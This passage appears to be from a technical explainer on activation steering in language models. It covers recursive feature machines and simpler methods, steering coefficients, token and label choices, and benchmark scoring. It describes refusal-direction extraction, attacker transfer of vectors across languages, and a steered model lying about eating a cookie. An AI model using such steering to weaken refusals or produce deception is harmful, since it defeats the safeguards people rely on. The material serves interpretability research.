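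### Four simpler methods

Simpler methods can also extract a concept vector from the same activations. Davarmanesh and colleagues compare the RFM with four of them. In every case, they scale the vector to length one and set its sign by correlation with the labels.

With $n_1$ prompts that have the concept and $n_0$ that don't, the difference in means is

$$v = \frac{1}{n_1} \sum_{y_i = 1} a_i \; - \; \frac{1}{n_0} \sum_{y_i = 0} a_i.$$

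Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which a set of points varies most. Here, each point is the difference between the activations of two paired prompts, one with the concept and one without. Beaglehole and colleagues first multiply each difference by +1 or −1 at random. PCA normally begins by subtracting the average, which would remove the concept direction if all the differences pointed along it. Random signs prevent this by bringing the average close to zero.

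Linear regression looks for a list of weights $w$, one for each number in the activation, that makes the weighted sum $w \cdot a_i$ as close as possible to the label. It minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} (y_i - w \cdot a_i)^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2,$$

and the weights themselves are the concept vector. The penalty $\lambda$ is needed because, with fewer prompts than dimensions, infinitely many lists of weights fit the labels perfectly.

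Logistic regression also uses a weighted sum but converts it into a probability, $1/(1 + e^{-w \cdot a})$, and finds the weights that make the actual labels most likely. Its concept vector is perpendicular to the boundary between the two groups.

Both kinds of regression can also learn from labels between 0 and 1, but PCA can't.

Even these simple methods can produce different vectors. Suppose a concept raises the first number in an activation by one and leaves the second unchanged, while longer prompts raise both, so that the two numbers have a correlation of 0.8 within each group. The difference in means is (1, 0), which matches the concept's effect. Linear regression with a small penalty gives about (0.78, −0.62). Subtracting some of the second number from the first improves the prediction because it removes much of the effect of length. But steering with this vector would also lower the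 second number, which the concept doesn't affect. This may partly explain why linear regression steered worst in most of the comparisons by Davarmanesh and colleagues.

### When an RFM should agree with them

An RFM can differ from a linear method only if its predictor is nonlinear. If the score were $f(a) = w \cdot a$, its gradient would be $w$ at every example. The AGOP would then be $w w^\top$, whose top eigenvector is $w$ scaled to length one, so the RFM would return the same direction as linear regression.

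The Laplace kernel has a similar link to the difference in means. Suppose the two groups are the same size and all the activations are about equally far apart, as points in a space of thousands of dimensions often are. The weights $\alpha_i$ then have nearly equal magnitudes, with positive signs for prompts with the concept and negative signs for the rest. In the gradient formula, the terms pointing towards one group and away from the other add up to a vector along the difference in means, which is almost the same at every example. The first round therefore gives a concept vector close to the difference in means, and later rounds should change it little.

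The "fear of marriage" prompts may come close to this case, because they all get their contrast from the same added sentence. The methods may therefore often perform alike, and Hsu and colleagues did find only small differences in steering between RFM, logistic regression and the difference in means when they fixed the steering coefficient.

### When an RFM can find more

Beaglehole and colleagues give two conditions under which an RFM should have an advantage. In both, they assume that the concept depends on only a few directions in activation space.

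One is that the concept doesn't increase steadily along its direction. Suppose a researcher labels product reviews 1 if they express a strong opinion, whether furious or delighted, and 0 if they are lukewarm, but the model represents only how positive a review is, with furious reviews at −1, lukewarm ones at 0 and delighted ones at 1. The strong reviews average 0, the same as the lukewarm ones, so the difference in means is zero. Linear and logistic regression also fail to find the direction. A kernel predictor can give high scores at both ends and a low score in the middle. With one review of each kind, a bandwidth of 1 and no penalty, its gradients at the three reviews are about −0.16, 0 and 0.16. These cancel in an average but not in the AGOP, which picks out the right direction.

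PCA would also find it here, because it too squares the differences. But PCA responds to whatever varies most between the paired prompts. If the reviews differ more in product type than in opinion, PCA will return a direction for product type. The AGOP includes only variation that changes the predictor's score. Beaglehole and colleagues therefore say the RFM performs a kind of "supervised PCA".

This kind of advantage helps detection more than steering. A monitor could flag both ends of the direction as strong opinions. But steering along the direction would make a review either angrier or happier, depending on a sign that the labels can't determine, and no single push would strengthen both positive and negative opinions.

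The other condition is that the concept takes up more than one direction. The difference in means and the two regressions return one vector for a yes-or-no concept, but the AGOP has a series of eigenvectors at right angles, ordered by importance. For detection, Beaglehole and colleagues used the top two on most of their yes-or-no benchmarks and the top three on one. For steering, they added a single vector per block. In *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, Winninger (2026) applied the idea to refusal, which recent work suggests has several dimensions. Winninger started the algorithm with information from a probe and identified a set of refusal directions in seconds. It is still unclear how these directions relate to the ones other methods find.

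### Why it takes less than a minute

Concept extraction runs the language model forward once per prompt and never generates text. Training or fine-tuning the model also requires a backward pass through all the blocks for every example, to calculate how each of the billions of weights contributed to the error, and repeats this process many times. The gradients in the AGOP are those of the small predictor, and they can be calculated directly with a short formula.

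Fitting the predictor also takes little compute. For 400 prompts, the table of similarities has 160,000 entries, and solving for the weights takes a tiny fraction of a second. Computing the AGOP takes more. By a rough count, one round at one block takes 20 billion multiplications, mostly to apply and update the matrix $M$, which is about as much arithmetic as an 8-billion-parameter model does to read two or three tokens. Eight rounds at 32 blocks with 30 combinations of settings would then take about as much arithmetic as reading 19,000 tokens. The 400 prompts themselves probably total about 16,000 tokens. Reading the prompts and computing the AGOP are both small workloads for a modern graphics processor, which is consistent with the time UC San Diego reports, less than a minute on one A100.

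Doubling the number of prompts doubles the work of reading them and computing the AGOP, makes the table of similarities four times as large, and makes solving for the weights take about eight times as long. This growth hardly matters with a few hundred prompts.

The main requirement is enough memory to hold the language model. For models with 8 and 9 billion parameters, Beaglehole and colleagues used a single graphics processor with about 40 gigabytes. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama, they needed two or three larger machines with about 100 gigabytes each, because the weights alone take up 140 gigabytes at the usual two bytes per weight.

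## Steering the model's output

Once every block has a concept vector, steering is a matter of addition. While the model runs, the software waits for a block to finish, adds a multiple of that block's concept vector to the activation of every token, and passes the changed activations to the next block. In symbols,

$$\tilde{a}_{\ell,t} = a_{\ell,t} + \varepsilon \, v_\ell,$$

where $a_{\ell,t}$ is the activation of token $t$ at block $\ell$, $v_\ell$ is the concept vector for that block and $\varepsilon$ is the steering coefficient. A positive coefficient strengthens the concept and a negative one suppresses it.

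The two-dimensional example used to explain extraction had the concept vector (0.97, 0.23). Suppose the model computes the activation (2, −1) for some token and the coefficient is 0.6. The software replaces the activation with

$$(2, -1) + 0.6 \times (0.97, 0.23) \approx (2.58, -0.86).$$

The activation has moved from 1.71 to 2.31 along the concept vector, and its position at right angles to the vector hasn't changed. A coefficient of −0.6 would have moved the activation to about (1.42, −1.14).

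All tokens get the same push, whether they come from the user's prompt or the model's own output. When someone steers a model towards fear of marriage, a comma gets the same push as the word "wedding". Hsu and colleagues later let the coefficient vary with the token and the block.

The pushes also accumulate, so the total shift is several times larger than the coefficient. Each block adds its own results to the activation it receives, so much of each push remains when the software adds the next. Suppose the software steers 31 blocks with a coefficient of 0.6. If the vectors all pointed the same way and the blocks did nothing else, the pushes would add up to a shift of 18.6. If the vectors were at right angles to one another, the total would be about 3.3. A real model presumably falls between the two, and its blocks also react to the changed input.

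In most of the February 2025 experiments, Beaglehole and colleagues steered every block. For the *Science* study, they skipped the first block, so they steered blocks 2 to 32 of the 8-billion-parameter Llama. Davarmanesh and colleagues, who followed the same procedure, explain that steering the first block tended to make the coefficient hard to tune.

### Finding a workable coefficient

To find coefficients, the researchers tried a handful of values, let the model write an answer with each, and kept the best result. Davarmanesh and colleagues generally set the range so that the smallest coefficient produces a response different from the unsteered one and the largest over-steers the model, causing it to write incomplete or incoherent text.

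One of the preprint's political examples may show an early stage of over-steering. With a "Republican" vector and a coefficient of 0.8, Llama's response to a remark about illegal immigration shifted in the intended direction but began to repeat itself. One sentence ran on through "and thus, the native population's way of life" to "and thus, the society as a whole".

Workable values differ enormously between models. For translating code, Beaglehole and colleagues tried 0.4 to 0.8 on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and 4 to 9 on Gemma 2 with 9 billion. For the 512-concept benchmark, Davarmanesh and colleagues used these ranges with yes-or-no labels, taking the Llama values from the *Science* study:

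| Model | Blocks steered | Coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 2–32 | 0.55–0.80 |
| Llama 3.1 and 3.3, 70 billion | 2–80 | 0.40–0.45 |
| Qwen 2.5, 14 billion | 2–48 | 6–9.5 |
| Qwen 2.5, 32 billion | 2–64 | 15–21 |

Gemma and Qwen probably need larger coefficients than Llama because their activations are longer. Concept vectors have length one in every model, but activations can be any size. A coefficient of 0.6 changes a typical activation by 6% if its length is 10, but by only 0.6% if its length is 100, which probably has no visible effect.

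An experiment by dlouapre, published on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, fits this explanation. Using a feature from a sparse autoencoder, dlouapre tried to make Llama 3.1 8B keep bringing up the Eiffel Tower, as Anthropic had made Claude do with the Golden Gate Bridge. The best steering strength was about half the typical activation size at the steered layer, and only a narrow range around it worked.

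The choice of coefficient also depends on the number of steered blocks. When Davarmanesh and colleagues steered only some of the blocks, they extended the search to coefficients of up to 4 on the small Llama and 6 on a large one. This makes sense if steering fewer blocks requires a stronger push at each one to get the same effect.

A steering coefficient that works for one concept may be wrong for another, even in the same model. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) tested 150 concepts with 50 prompts each on three models of 1.7 to 3 billion parameters, and found that the useful range of coefficients varied with the concept, the prompt and the extraction method. On two of the models, vectors from a trained probe needed coefficients about 20 times larger than difference-in-means vectors did. On the third, the probe vectors needed coefficients less than a twentieth as large as on the other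 two. A published coefficient is therefore of little use with a different model or extraction method.

### Translating code and sentences

The most careful steering test in the February 2025 preprint involved computer programs. Beaglehole and colleagues gave the model a Python program and asked for "a single, different re-writing of this program with the same function". They added the JavaScript vector while the model wrote. The prompt didn't mention JavaScript, so any JavaScript in the answer had to come from the vector.

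They scored the answers in two steps. A simple program counted code fragments typical of each language, such as "def" and "elif" for Python and "function" and "console.log" for JavaScript. An answer failed unless the JavaScript fragments outnumbered the Python ones. GPT-4o then rated each remaining translation from 1 to 5 and was told not to deduct points for changed names.

On Llama and Gemma, RFM vectors did best overall. Linear and logistic regression also did better than difference in means and PCA, and PCA produced no valid translations. The methods that train a predictor on the labels therefore did better than those that don't, which is one of the clearest differences between extraction methods in the preprint.

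To check GPT-4o's ratings, the researchers randomly picked 15 programs that had scored 5 and tested them by hand. Fourteen ran and passed at least five test cases, and the last one did so after they deleted an extra curly brace. The high ratings therefore reflected more than the code's appearance. But with a sample of 15, the true share of top-rated programs that work could be as low as about 70%, and the check doesn't show whether GPT-4o gave low scores to working programs.

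The test for human languages followed the same plan. OpenAI's o1 model wrote 100 English statements and questions, and the researchers asked the steered model for another version of each "with the same meaning", again without naming a language. After a check that the answer was in the target language, GPT-4o rated it from 1 to 4. The average ratings were:

| Method | Llama, Mandarin | Llama, German | Llama, Spanish | Gemma, Mandarin | Gemma, German | Gemma, Spanish |
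|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFM | 3.92 | 3.76 | 3.87 | 3.80 | 3.92 | 3.93 |
| Linear regression | 3.95 | 3.75 | 3.81 | 3.76 | 3.89 | 3.82 |
| Logistic regression | 3.95 | 3.75 | 3.86 | 3.83 | 3.93 | 3.92 |
| Difference in means | 3.94 | 3.76 | 3.86 | 3.82 | 3.94 | 3.93 |
| PCA | 3.91 | 3.79 | 3.89 | 3.89 | 3.86 | 3.85 |

No method stands out. All the averages are close to the maximum of 4, and the judge was instructed not to penalise awkward or excessive wording, so this test couldn't have revealed a small advantage. It does show that even the simplest methods can find a direction that changes a sentence's language and mostly keeps its meaning.

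When the model answers a question instead of rephrasing a sentence, steering can change the content as well as the language. Asked in English what one can buy in a grocery store, Llama with the Mandarin vector answered in Chinese about supermarkets in China, and its list included steamed buns and fried dough sticks. The unsteered list had included yogurt and cottage cheese. Asked about flu symptoms, the same steered model recommended antibiotics for "bacterial flu", which doesn't exist, because influenza is a virus. The vector may not have caused this mistake, since the model might also have made it in Chinese without steering. But a test that checked only whether the answer was in Mandarin would have counted it as a success.

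In the JavaScript test, steering replaced an instruction that the prompt left out. The revised study's May 2025 abstract makes a stronger claim, that steering can also improve a model's capabilities beyond standard prompting. UC San Diego gives translation from Python to C++ as an example. A narrow task like this is a good test of the effect because people can run the translated program to see whether it works.

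### Word senses, star ratings and honesty

Vectors computed from the Wikipedia sentences about Isaac and Cam Newton could change which man a model wrote about. Beaglehole and colleagues asked Llama "What is Newton known for?" while adding the Cam Newton vectors. With RFM vectors, the model described a quarterback for the Carolina Panthers who led his team to the Super Bowl in 2016 and lost to Denver. With PCA vectors, it described a basketball champion with the Los Angeles Lakers. With vectors from linear regression, it described the laws of motion and then credited Newton with inventing the first baseball.

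The PCA and regression vectors had apparently captured something like "American sport" without the particular athlete. The researchers tried coefficients from 0.3 to 0.8 and two choices of blocks for each method, so a badly chosen strength probably doesn't explain the difference. But they compared the methods on three questions that they had selected. The RFM answers also contain mistakes. When the model was steered towards Isaac Newton and asked about Cam Newton's accomplishments, it gave "Cam Newton" a birth year of 1646. Its unsteered answer to another question gave the year as 1643.

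A steered model may make up facts to fit the concept it is steered towards. When asked what kind of bank a teller went to, Llama steered with the "river" vectors answered that it was a riverbank and that a teller is a person who studies the environment. When steered towards hallucination, it answered a question about the percentage of forest fires that cause earthquakes by assuming a uniformly distributed random variable and arriving at 0.529.

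The star-rating experiment tested whether steering works by degrees. The researchers learned a vector from customers' ratings of household appliances and had o1 list 100 things that people might review. They then asked the steered model to review an "average" version of each, and varied the coefficient. As the coefficient changed, the average rating moved between the bottom and the top of the scale, with moderately bad and moderately good reviews in between. The vector also worked on subjects other than appliances. Llama could write a negative review of a Harry Potter film or praise a student's poor homework, and still refer to details of the film or the homework.

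The results on reviews suggest that steering can adjust a concept by degrees, at least for positive and negative opinion, where the training labels were also graded. This matters in practice because a user may want a model to be slightly more cautious or a little less flattering, which would be impossible if steering could only switch a concept on or off.

The revised study also reports using steering to reduce misaligned behaviour, including deception. In one example from the February version, the prompt tells Llama that it has eaten a cookie and that its mother wants to know why one is missing. Llama blamed a cookie fairy without steering, but admitted eating the cookie when steered with an honesty vector. On a similar prompt, a dishonesty vector made it whisper and giggle through a story about a secret society of ninja cookies.

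The training prompts for these vectors told the model to pretend to be an honest or an untruthful person, and the dishonest answer reads like an actor overplaying a liar. A believable lie is more serious, and the cookie example can't show whether subtracting this vector would prevent one.

### Several concepts and several languages

To steer towards two concepts at once, Beaglehole and colleagues add their vectors together at each block before applying the coefficient:

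$$\tilde{a}_{\ell,t} = a_{\ell,t} + \varepsilon \, (\alpha \, v_\ell + \beta \, w_\ell).$$

To get dishonest answers in verse, the researchers gave poetry a weight of 1.2 and dishonesty a weight of 1.0, then multiplied both by an overall coefficient of 0.4. This pushed the model 0.48 towards poetry and 0.40 towards dishonesty. If the two vectors are at right angles, the combined push has a length of about 0.62, well inside the range that works for a single concept. Two full-strength pushes of 0.6 would have combined to 0.85, which might have been too much.

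When two concept vectors are not at right angles, adding one to the activation also moves it along the other. If the cosine between the dishonesty and poetry vectors is 0.3, a push of 0.40 towards dishonesty adds 0.12 towards poetry. A small overlap is easy to correct for by changing the weights on the two vectors, but a large one may make it impossible to strengthen one concept without the other.

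Two earlier groups had reported failures when they added several vectors in the same layer, but Beaglehole and colleagues present the ability to combine concepts as an advantage of their method. The February preprint supports this claim with sample answers in poetic or Shakespearean English, which show that some pairs of concepts can work together but not how often they do. The May revision lists combining concepts among its main findings.

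The revision also reports that concept vectors are "remarkably transferable across human languages". A vector learned from English prompts can steer the model in another language, so there is no need to write new examples for each language. But an attacker who finds a useful vector in English may also be able to use it in every language the model can write.

A concept such as "afraid of marriage" may transfer between English and Hindi because models often share representations across languages. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) reports that sparse autoencoders trained on the activations of two 8-billion-parameter models, Llama 3 and Aya, found features for grammatical concepts that were active across very different languages. This is only indirect support, since a fear is a much richer concept than a point of grammar. The translation tests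 also fit the idea, since adding a language vector changed the words and kept most of the meaning, although the steamed buns example shows that language and meaning aren't completely separate.

The steering rule does not refer to words, so it also applies to models that process images. Information from the picture reaches the activations of the text tokens, where the software adds the vector. The team used this method to produce the conspiracy theorist's view of the "Blue Marble" photograph. The revised study also includes reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The software steers every token, so it affects those steps as well as the answer.

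### How GPT-4o scored the 512 concepts

For the benchmark, the researchers asked each steered model five questions, with a different set for each of the five classes. According to Davarmanesh and colleagues, a model steered towards a fear might be asked to name the scariest thing in the world, and one steered towards a mood might be asked how it feels today. GPT-4o scored each answer 1 if it fitted the concept and 0 if it didn't.

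The researchers asked every question once for each coefficient and kept the highest score. A concept's score is the average over its five questions, so it can be 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1. The score for a class is the average over its concepts. A class score of 50% could mean that the model passed every question for half the concepts and none for the others, or that it passed about half the questions for every concept.

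When Davarmanesh and colleagues ran the *Science* study's settings on the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the RFM averaged 49.3%, ranging from 10.3% for fears to 99.0% for moods. Its lead was modest, since the four simpler methods averaged between 40.2% and 44.6%. Results varied far more with the type of concept than with the method. The group's own changes later raised the RFM's average substantially.

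Keeping the best score for each question makes steering look more reliable than it would be in use. Suppose a concept passes two questions only at a coefficient of 0.55, two others only at 0.7 and the last only at 0.8. It gets the maximum score of 1, even though it passes at most two of the five questions at any single coefficient. Someone who deploys a steered model usually has to choose one coefficient in advance and can't ask a judge to pick the best of six answers.

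The rule also makes passing by chance more likely. If an answer had a 20% chance of passing at each coefficient, the chance of at least one pass in six independent attempts would be 74%. The effect may be smaller in practice. When Davarmanesh and colleagues extended the range on the small Llama by adding four coefficients to the original six, the average over the five classes stayed at about 78%.

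The same comparison gives an idea of how noisy the scores are. The score for places fell from 78% to 73% with more coefficients. Adding coefficients can't lower a best score unless the answers or judgements for the earlier coefficients change between runs, so a difference of a few points between two methods may not mean much.

*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) tests steering more strictly, by choosing the strength for each method on a validation set and then applying that value to new questions. This measures how well a fixed setting works on untried prompts, which is what a user would want to know.

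GPT-4o can also judge the concept correctly but miss other faults in the answer. The questions in the published samples ask for answers of 20 words or less, so a steered model that would become incoherent in a longer answer can still pass. In one sample for "number theorist", the steered model asks whether the "asymptotic growth" of a zero of the Riemann zeta function determines the distribution of prime numbers. The vocabulary is right, but a zero is a fixed number, so it doesn't grow. Davarmanesh and colleagues present this as an example of improved steering, which is fair for their purpose because the model does sound more like a number theorist, even though that doesn't make it any better at number theory.

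A steered model may also pass the benchmark by using stereotypes. A model steered towards Albert Einstein addressed the user as "mein young friend", and one steered towards love of Copenhagen described itself as "hygge-loving", which made the concepts easy to recognise. Because GPT-4o also proposed the concepts, the benchmark partly measures whether a steered model matches how GPT-4o would portray a medievalist or a fan of Boston. Ratings from people, or from an unrelated model, would show how much this affects the scores.

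A judge that scores only one concept also won't detect changes in other behaviour. *SteeringSafety* (2025) is an evaluation framework for finding such side effects, for example whether steering a model to hallucinate less also makes it more sycophantic or changes its answers to simple moral questions. These side effects matter far more if a company wants to leave an honesty vector switched on for all its users than if a model is playing a character who fears buttons in a demonstration.

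The benchmark's focus on roles and moods also limits it. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* found that models were much harder to steer towards surface features of text, such as emoji use or punctuation style, than towards abstract concepts. A high score on the 512 concepts therefore doesn't mean a vector could reliably make a model stop using exclamation marks.

### Are larger models easier to steer?

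The revised study reports that newer and larger models are more steerable. One possible reason is that they represent concepts more clearly. Another is that larger models generally contain more of the information the test requires, such as facts about the Middle Ages when a model has to pass as a medievalist. The same steering could then produce a higher score in a larger model even if it had no stronger effect on the activations.

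Later results from Radhakrishnan's group don't show a consistent trend with model size. Using yes-or-no labels and their own way of choosing tokens, Davarmanesh and colleagues got an average of 78.2% on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and 83.0% on the 70-billion-parameter version, which supports the claim about size. But the newer Llama 3.3, which also has 70 billion parameters, scored 74.7%, less than the small model. With labels graded by attention, the small model scored 94.8%, while the large ones scored 72.5% and 83.0%.

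These figures suggest that the effect of model size depends on how one extracts the vector. They don't refute the original finding, which came from a different procedure and different models. In the *Science* study, the largest coefficient in the range used for the small Llama was 45% above the smallest, compared with only about 13% for the 70-billion-parameter models. If steering begins to work at the low end of each range and the text breaks down at the high end, a large model may be steerable but need much finer tuning of the coefficient.

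The kind of concept could matter as well. *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* describes an attempt to make models give a false answer to a factual question. A steering strength counted as usable only if the model gave the wrong answer and could still handle five simple Python questions. Small models had usable strengths, but the larger ones became incoherent before they gave the wrong answer. A model can play someone who is afraid of buttons without contradicting anything it has learned, whereas a false answer to a factual question contradicts what it has learned. Larger models could therefore be better at taking on a role and still be harder to push into a factual error.

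## Choosing the token, the labels and the layers

With the settings of the *Science* study, the small Llama passed 99.0% of the questions about moods but only 10.3% of those about fears. Davarmanesh and colleagues raised the score for fears to 74.5% by recording each activation two tokens earlier in the prompt, with the same model, prompts, questions and RFM. The low score was therefore largely due to the choice of token, not to the model representing fears poorly.

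In a study from early 2026, Davarmanesh and colleagues examine three choices: which token's activation to record, how to label the prompts and which blocks to steer. A better choice of token raised the small Llama's average from 49.3% to 78.2%, and grading the labels raised it to 94.8%. They also report this last figure as "above 90%" in one place and "about 95%" in another. Under the benchmark's scoring rule, the percentages are average shares of questions passed, although the researchers describe them as shares of concepts steered.

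### Four tokens before the reply

For Llama, every training prompt ends with the same four tokens: a marker that opens a header, the word "assistant", a marker that closes the header, and a newline. All four come after the added sentence that introduces the concept, so any of them can carry information from it. In the February 2025 preprint, Beaglehole and colleagues recorded the last token of each prompt. For the *Science* study, they used the next-to-last token, the closing marker, at every block.

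These are the small Llama's scores, in per cent, for RFM vectors from each token. The last two columns show the results of the new methods:

| Class | Opening marker | "assistant" | Closing marker | Newline | Token chosen by attention | Same, with graded labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fears | 74.5 | 9.3 | 10.3 | 12.1 | 72.7 | 91.5 |
| Places | 76.7 | 6.7 | 20.0 | 23.3 | 77.9 | 95.6 |
| Personas | 46.4 | 24.7 | 62.5 | 33.4 | 62.7 | 93.6 |
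| Experts | 36.3 | 13.5 | 54.7 | 33.9 | 78.6 | 96.5 |
| Moods | 72.5 | 78.8 | 99.0 | 96.9 | 99.0 | 96.9 |
| Average | 61.3 | 26.6 | 49.3 | 39.9 | 78.2 | 94.8 |

In their main text, Davarmanesh and colleagues report a score of about 9% for the closing marker on fears, which is closer to the score for "assistant".

The opening marker is the best token for fears and places, and the closing marker is best for personas, experts and moods. Using the opening marker throughout would have given the *Science* study a higher average, but moods would have dropped from 99.0% to 72.5%. The pattern may arise because the model uses the last tokens to prepare the first words of its reply. A mood can show in the first word, but the object of a fear may come up only later.

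The sample answers fit this idea. The researchers used a vector from the closing marker to steer the model towards a fear of bacteria, then asked it for the scariest thing in the world. The model described being trapped in a never-ending nightmare, so the vector seems to have captured fear but not its object. With a vector from better-chosen tokens, the model named tapeworms in contaminated water, which is much closer, although tapeworms aren't bacteria.

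### Choosing the token by attention

The token can differ between blocks, but choosing among four tokens at each of 32 blocks gives $4^{32}$ combinations, about 18 billion billion. Testing one combination on the whole benchmark with six coefficients takes more than 15,000 steered answers. Davarmanesh and colleagues therefore needed a rule that could pick tokens without generating text, and they based it on attention.

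Attention is a set of weights, adding up to 1, that determines how much the current token and each earlier one contribute when a block updates the current token's activation. If a token's weights on the added sentence are large, its activation takes in a lot from that sentence, so it is a promising place to look for the concept. At each block $\ell$, the rule picks the token

$$t_\ell = \arg\max_{t} \; \max_{p} \; \sum_{j} A^{(\ell)}_{t,j}(p),$$

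where $t$ runs over the four candidates, $p$ over the prompts that contain the added sentence, and $j$ over the tokens of that sentence. $A^{(\ell)}_{t,j}(p)$ is the attention weight from token $t$ to token $j$. In words, the software adds up each candidate's weights on the sentence, finds the highest total that the candidate reaches on any prompt, and picks the candidate with the highest of these totals.

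Suppose there are only two candidates and two prompts, one about the statement "Money can't buy happiness" and one about "Life is what you make of it". With invented numbers, the total attention to the added sentence at one block might be:

| Candidate | "Money" prompt | "Life" prompt | Highest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening marker | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| Newline | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.25 |

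The rule picks the opening marker because 0.40 is the highest total. A rule based on averages would have picked the newline.

This detail also matters on the real benchmark. When Davarmanesh and colleagues used averages, the overall score fell from 78.2% to 73.1%. Places fell from 77.9% to 52.7%, while personas rose from 62.7% to 68.3%. The new method is therefore also sensitive to small choices, although both versions of the rule did far better than the closing marker alone. The researchers also tried picking the token whose activation differed most in size between prompts with and without the sentence. That worked less well than attention, perhaps because some of the difference comes from the tokens' later position rather than from the concept.

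Most of the improvement comes from matching the token to the class of concept. Using the best fixed token for each class would give an average of 73.5%, about five points less than the attention rule. Almost all of that gap comes from the experts class, where the rule scored 78.6% and the best fixed token 54.7%. Using different tokens at different blocks apparently helps for this class. Nobody knows the best fixed token for a new class in advance, but the attention rule finds a good one without steering tests.

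The choice of token also mattered more than the choice between most extraction methods. Using the attention rule instead of the closing marker raised the score for difference in means from 42.1% to 74.4%, for PCA from 40.9% to 73.8% and for logistic regression from 44.6% to 69.7%. Linear regression improved less, from 40.2% to 50.8%. Difference in means with well-chosen tokens did much better than an RFM with the token from the *Science* study. When both methods used the attention rule, the RFM's lead over difference in means shrank from 7.2 to 3.8 points.

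Attention to the added sentence is still only an indirect sign that a token's activation contains the concept. A token can also get the concept from another token whose activation already contains it. Its own attention weights on the added sentence may then be small, in which case the rule will not select it.

### Grading the labels

Yes-or-no labels treat every prompt with the added sentence as an equally good example of the concept. Davarmanesh and colleagues replace the 1 with the chosen token's total attention to the sentence, and keep 0 for prompts without it:

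$$y_p^{(\ell)} = \begin{cases} \sum_{j} A^{(\ell)}_{t_\ell, j}(p) & \text{if } p \text{ contains the added sentence,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The labels can therefore differ from block to block. In the invented example, the "Money" prompt gets the label 0.40 and the "Life" prompt gets 0.04.

To see why this can help, suppose the first number in an activation represents fear of marriage and the second only reflects the length of the prompt. Without the added sentence, both prompts have the activation (0, 0). Adding the sentence changes the activation to (1, 0.5) for the "Money" prompt and (0.1, 0.5) for the "Life" prompt. The fear is strong in one and weak in the other, but both prompts grew longer by the same amount.

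With yes-or-no labels, a linear predictor has to give both prompts a score of 1. The weights that do this are (0, 2), so the predictor measures length and ignores the fear. With the graded labels, it has to give scores of 0.40 and 0.04. The weights that do this are (0.4, 0), so it measures only the fear. This works perfectly because the invented attention values are exactly proportional to the fear. In a real model they can at best be roughly proportional, and the method depends on their being at least that close.

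On the small Llama, graded labels raised the RFM's average from 78.2% to 94.8% and linear regression's from 50.8% to 83.5%. Linear regression gained more, as one would expect if yes-or-no labels had led it to rely on side effects of the added sentence. The usual forms of difference in means and PCA don't use graded labels, so the RFM's advantage is clearer here than in the comparison with yes-or-no labels.

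Davarmanesh and colleagues tried ten coefficients with graded labels and only six with yes-or-no labels. But the yes-or-no labels still averaged about 78% when tried with the same ten coefficients, so the extra attempts don't explain the difference.

Some sample answers improved a great deal with graded labels. The researchers steered Llama towards "demographer" and asked it for a question that had got it hooked. With yes-or-no labels, it asked how to boost self-confidence in 30 days. With graded labels, it asked what percentage of the world's population would live in cities by 2050. Other samples are less convincing. When steered towards love of Columbus, the model said it wished to be a master explorer, apparently confusing the city with Christopher Columbus. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model named Hangzhou as its favourite place whether the researchers steered it towards love of Bogotá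 or of Cairo.

Larger models benefit less consistently from graded labels. With the original 400 statements, graded labels lowered the average of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 by about ten points but raised that of Llama 3.3 by about eight. With 1,200 statements, graded labels did better than yes-or-no labels on both models, reaching 84.3% on Llama 3.1 (about one point more) and 85.9% on Llama 3.3 (about 14 points more). Graded labels may therefore need more than 400 statements on some large models. The researchers also searched a wider range of coefficients with graded labels on these models, up to 0.58 instead of 0.45, which could account for some of the gain on Llama 3.3.

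### Finding the blocks where a concept is active

The third change concerns where to add the vectors. A block has several separate sets of attention weights, called heads, and Davarmanesh and colleagues test each head for unusually high attention to the added sentence. The total alone isn't enough, since a long sentence can collect a lot of attention just by taking up many positions. They therefore use a permutation test, which compares the real total with totals from shuffled data:

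1. For the token chosen at that block, the software adds up the head's weights on the added sentence.
2. It shuffles the weights randomly among the positions in the prompt and adds up the weights that now fall on the sentence. It does this 500 times.
3. If no more than about 1% of the shuffles give a total as high as the real one, the head's attention to the sentence counts as significant.

The shuffling leaves out the chosen token's weight on itself and the first token of the prompt, which tends to attract attention whatever it is. Suppose all the weights are different, and the sentence takes up two of 30 positions and has the two largest weights. On average, one shuffle in 435 would match that, so the head would normally pass. With only eight positions, one in 28 would match, so the head would usually fail.

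A block's concept enrichment score is the number of significant results averaged over heads and prompts. To test whether the score helps with steering, the researchers took 25 random concepts, five from each class, and steered only the highest-scoring or only the lowest-scoring blocks, trying every possible number of blocks. The high-scoring blocks worked much better. On the small Llama, however, steering all the blocks worked best. The study's best-known result, 94.8%, came from steering blocks 2 to 32, so selecting blocks by score did not contribute to it. Llama 3.3 did best with about 70 of its 80 blocks and almost as well with half of them.

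The scores also show roughly where each model uses the added sentence. In the small Llama, they were generally highest in blocks 5 to 20 and close to zero in the first few and last few, which fits the common practice of steering small models in the middle blocks. In the larger models, a smaller share of the blocks had high scores, towards the start in Llama 3.3 and towards the end in the two Qwen models. For places and personas, Llama 3.3 had two high-scoring ranges, roughly blocks 10 to 40 and 65 to 75. A block range that works for one model may therefore work poorly for another.

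The middle layer isn't always the right choice for small models either. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) describes a way to choose a layer by applying the model's readout to each layer's activations and checking whether the concept is already visible there. In a demonstration on two models of about 1 and 2 billion parameters, the researchers tried to change the answer "London" to "Paris". Steering the recommended layer changed the models' completions, while steering the middle layer had no effect.

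The best layer can also change from one question to the next. In *Where to Steer*, Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026) steered two older chat models one layer at a time, using two-choice questions about 13 behaviours. They measured how strongly a model's preference for the target answer grew with the coefficient. Using the best layer for each question instead of one fixed layer increased this effect by an average of 55% in a 32-layer Llama model and 86% in a 40-layer Qwen model. On average, the best layer was 3.8 layers from the fixed one in the Llama model and 6.5 in the Qwen model.

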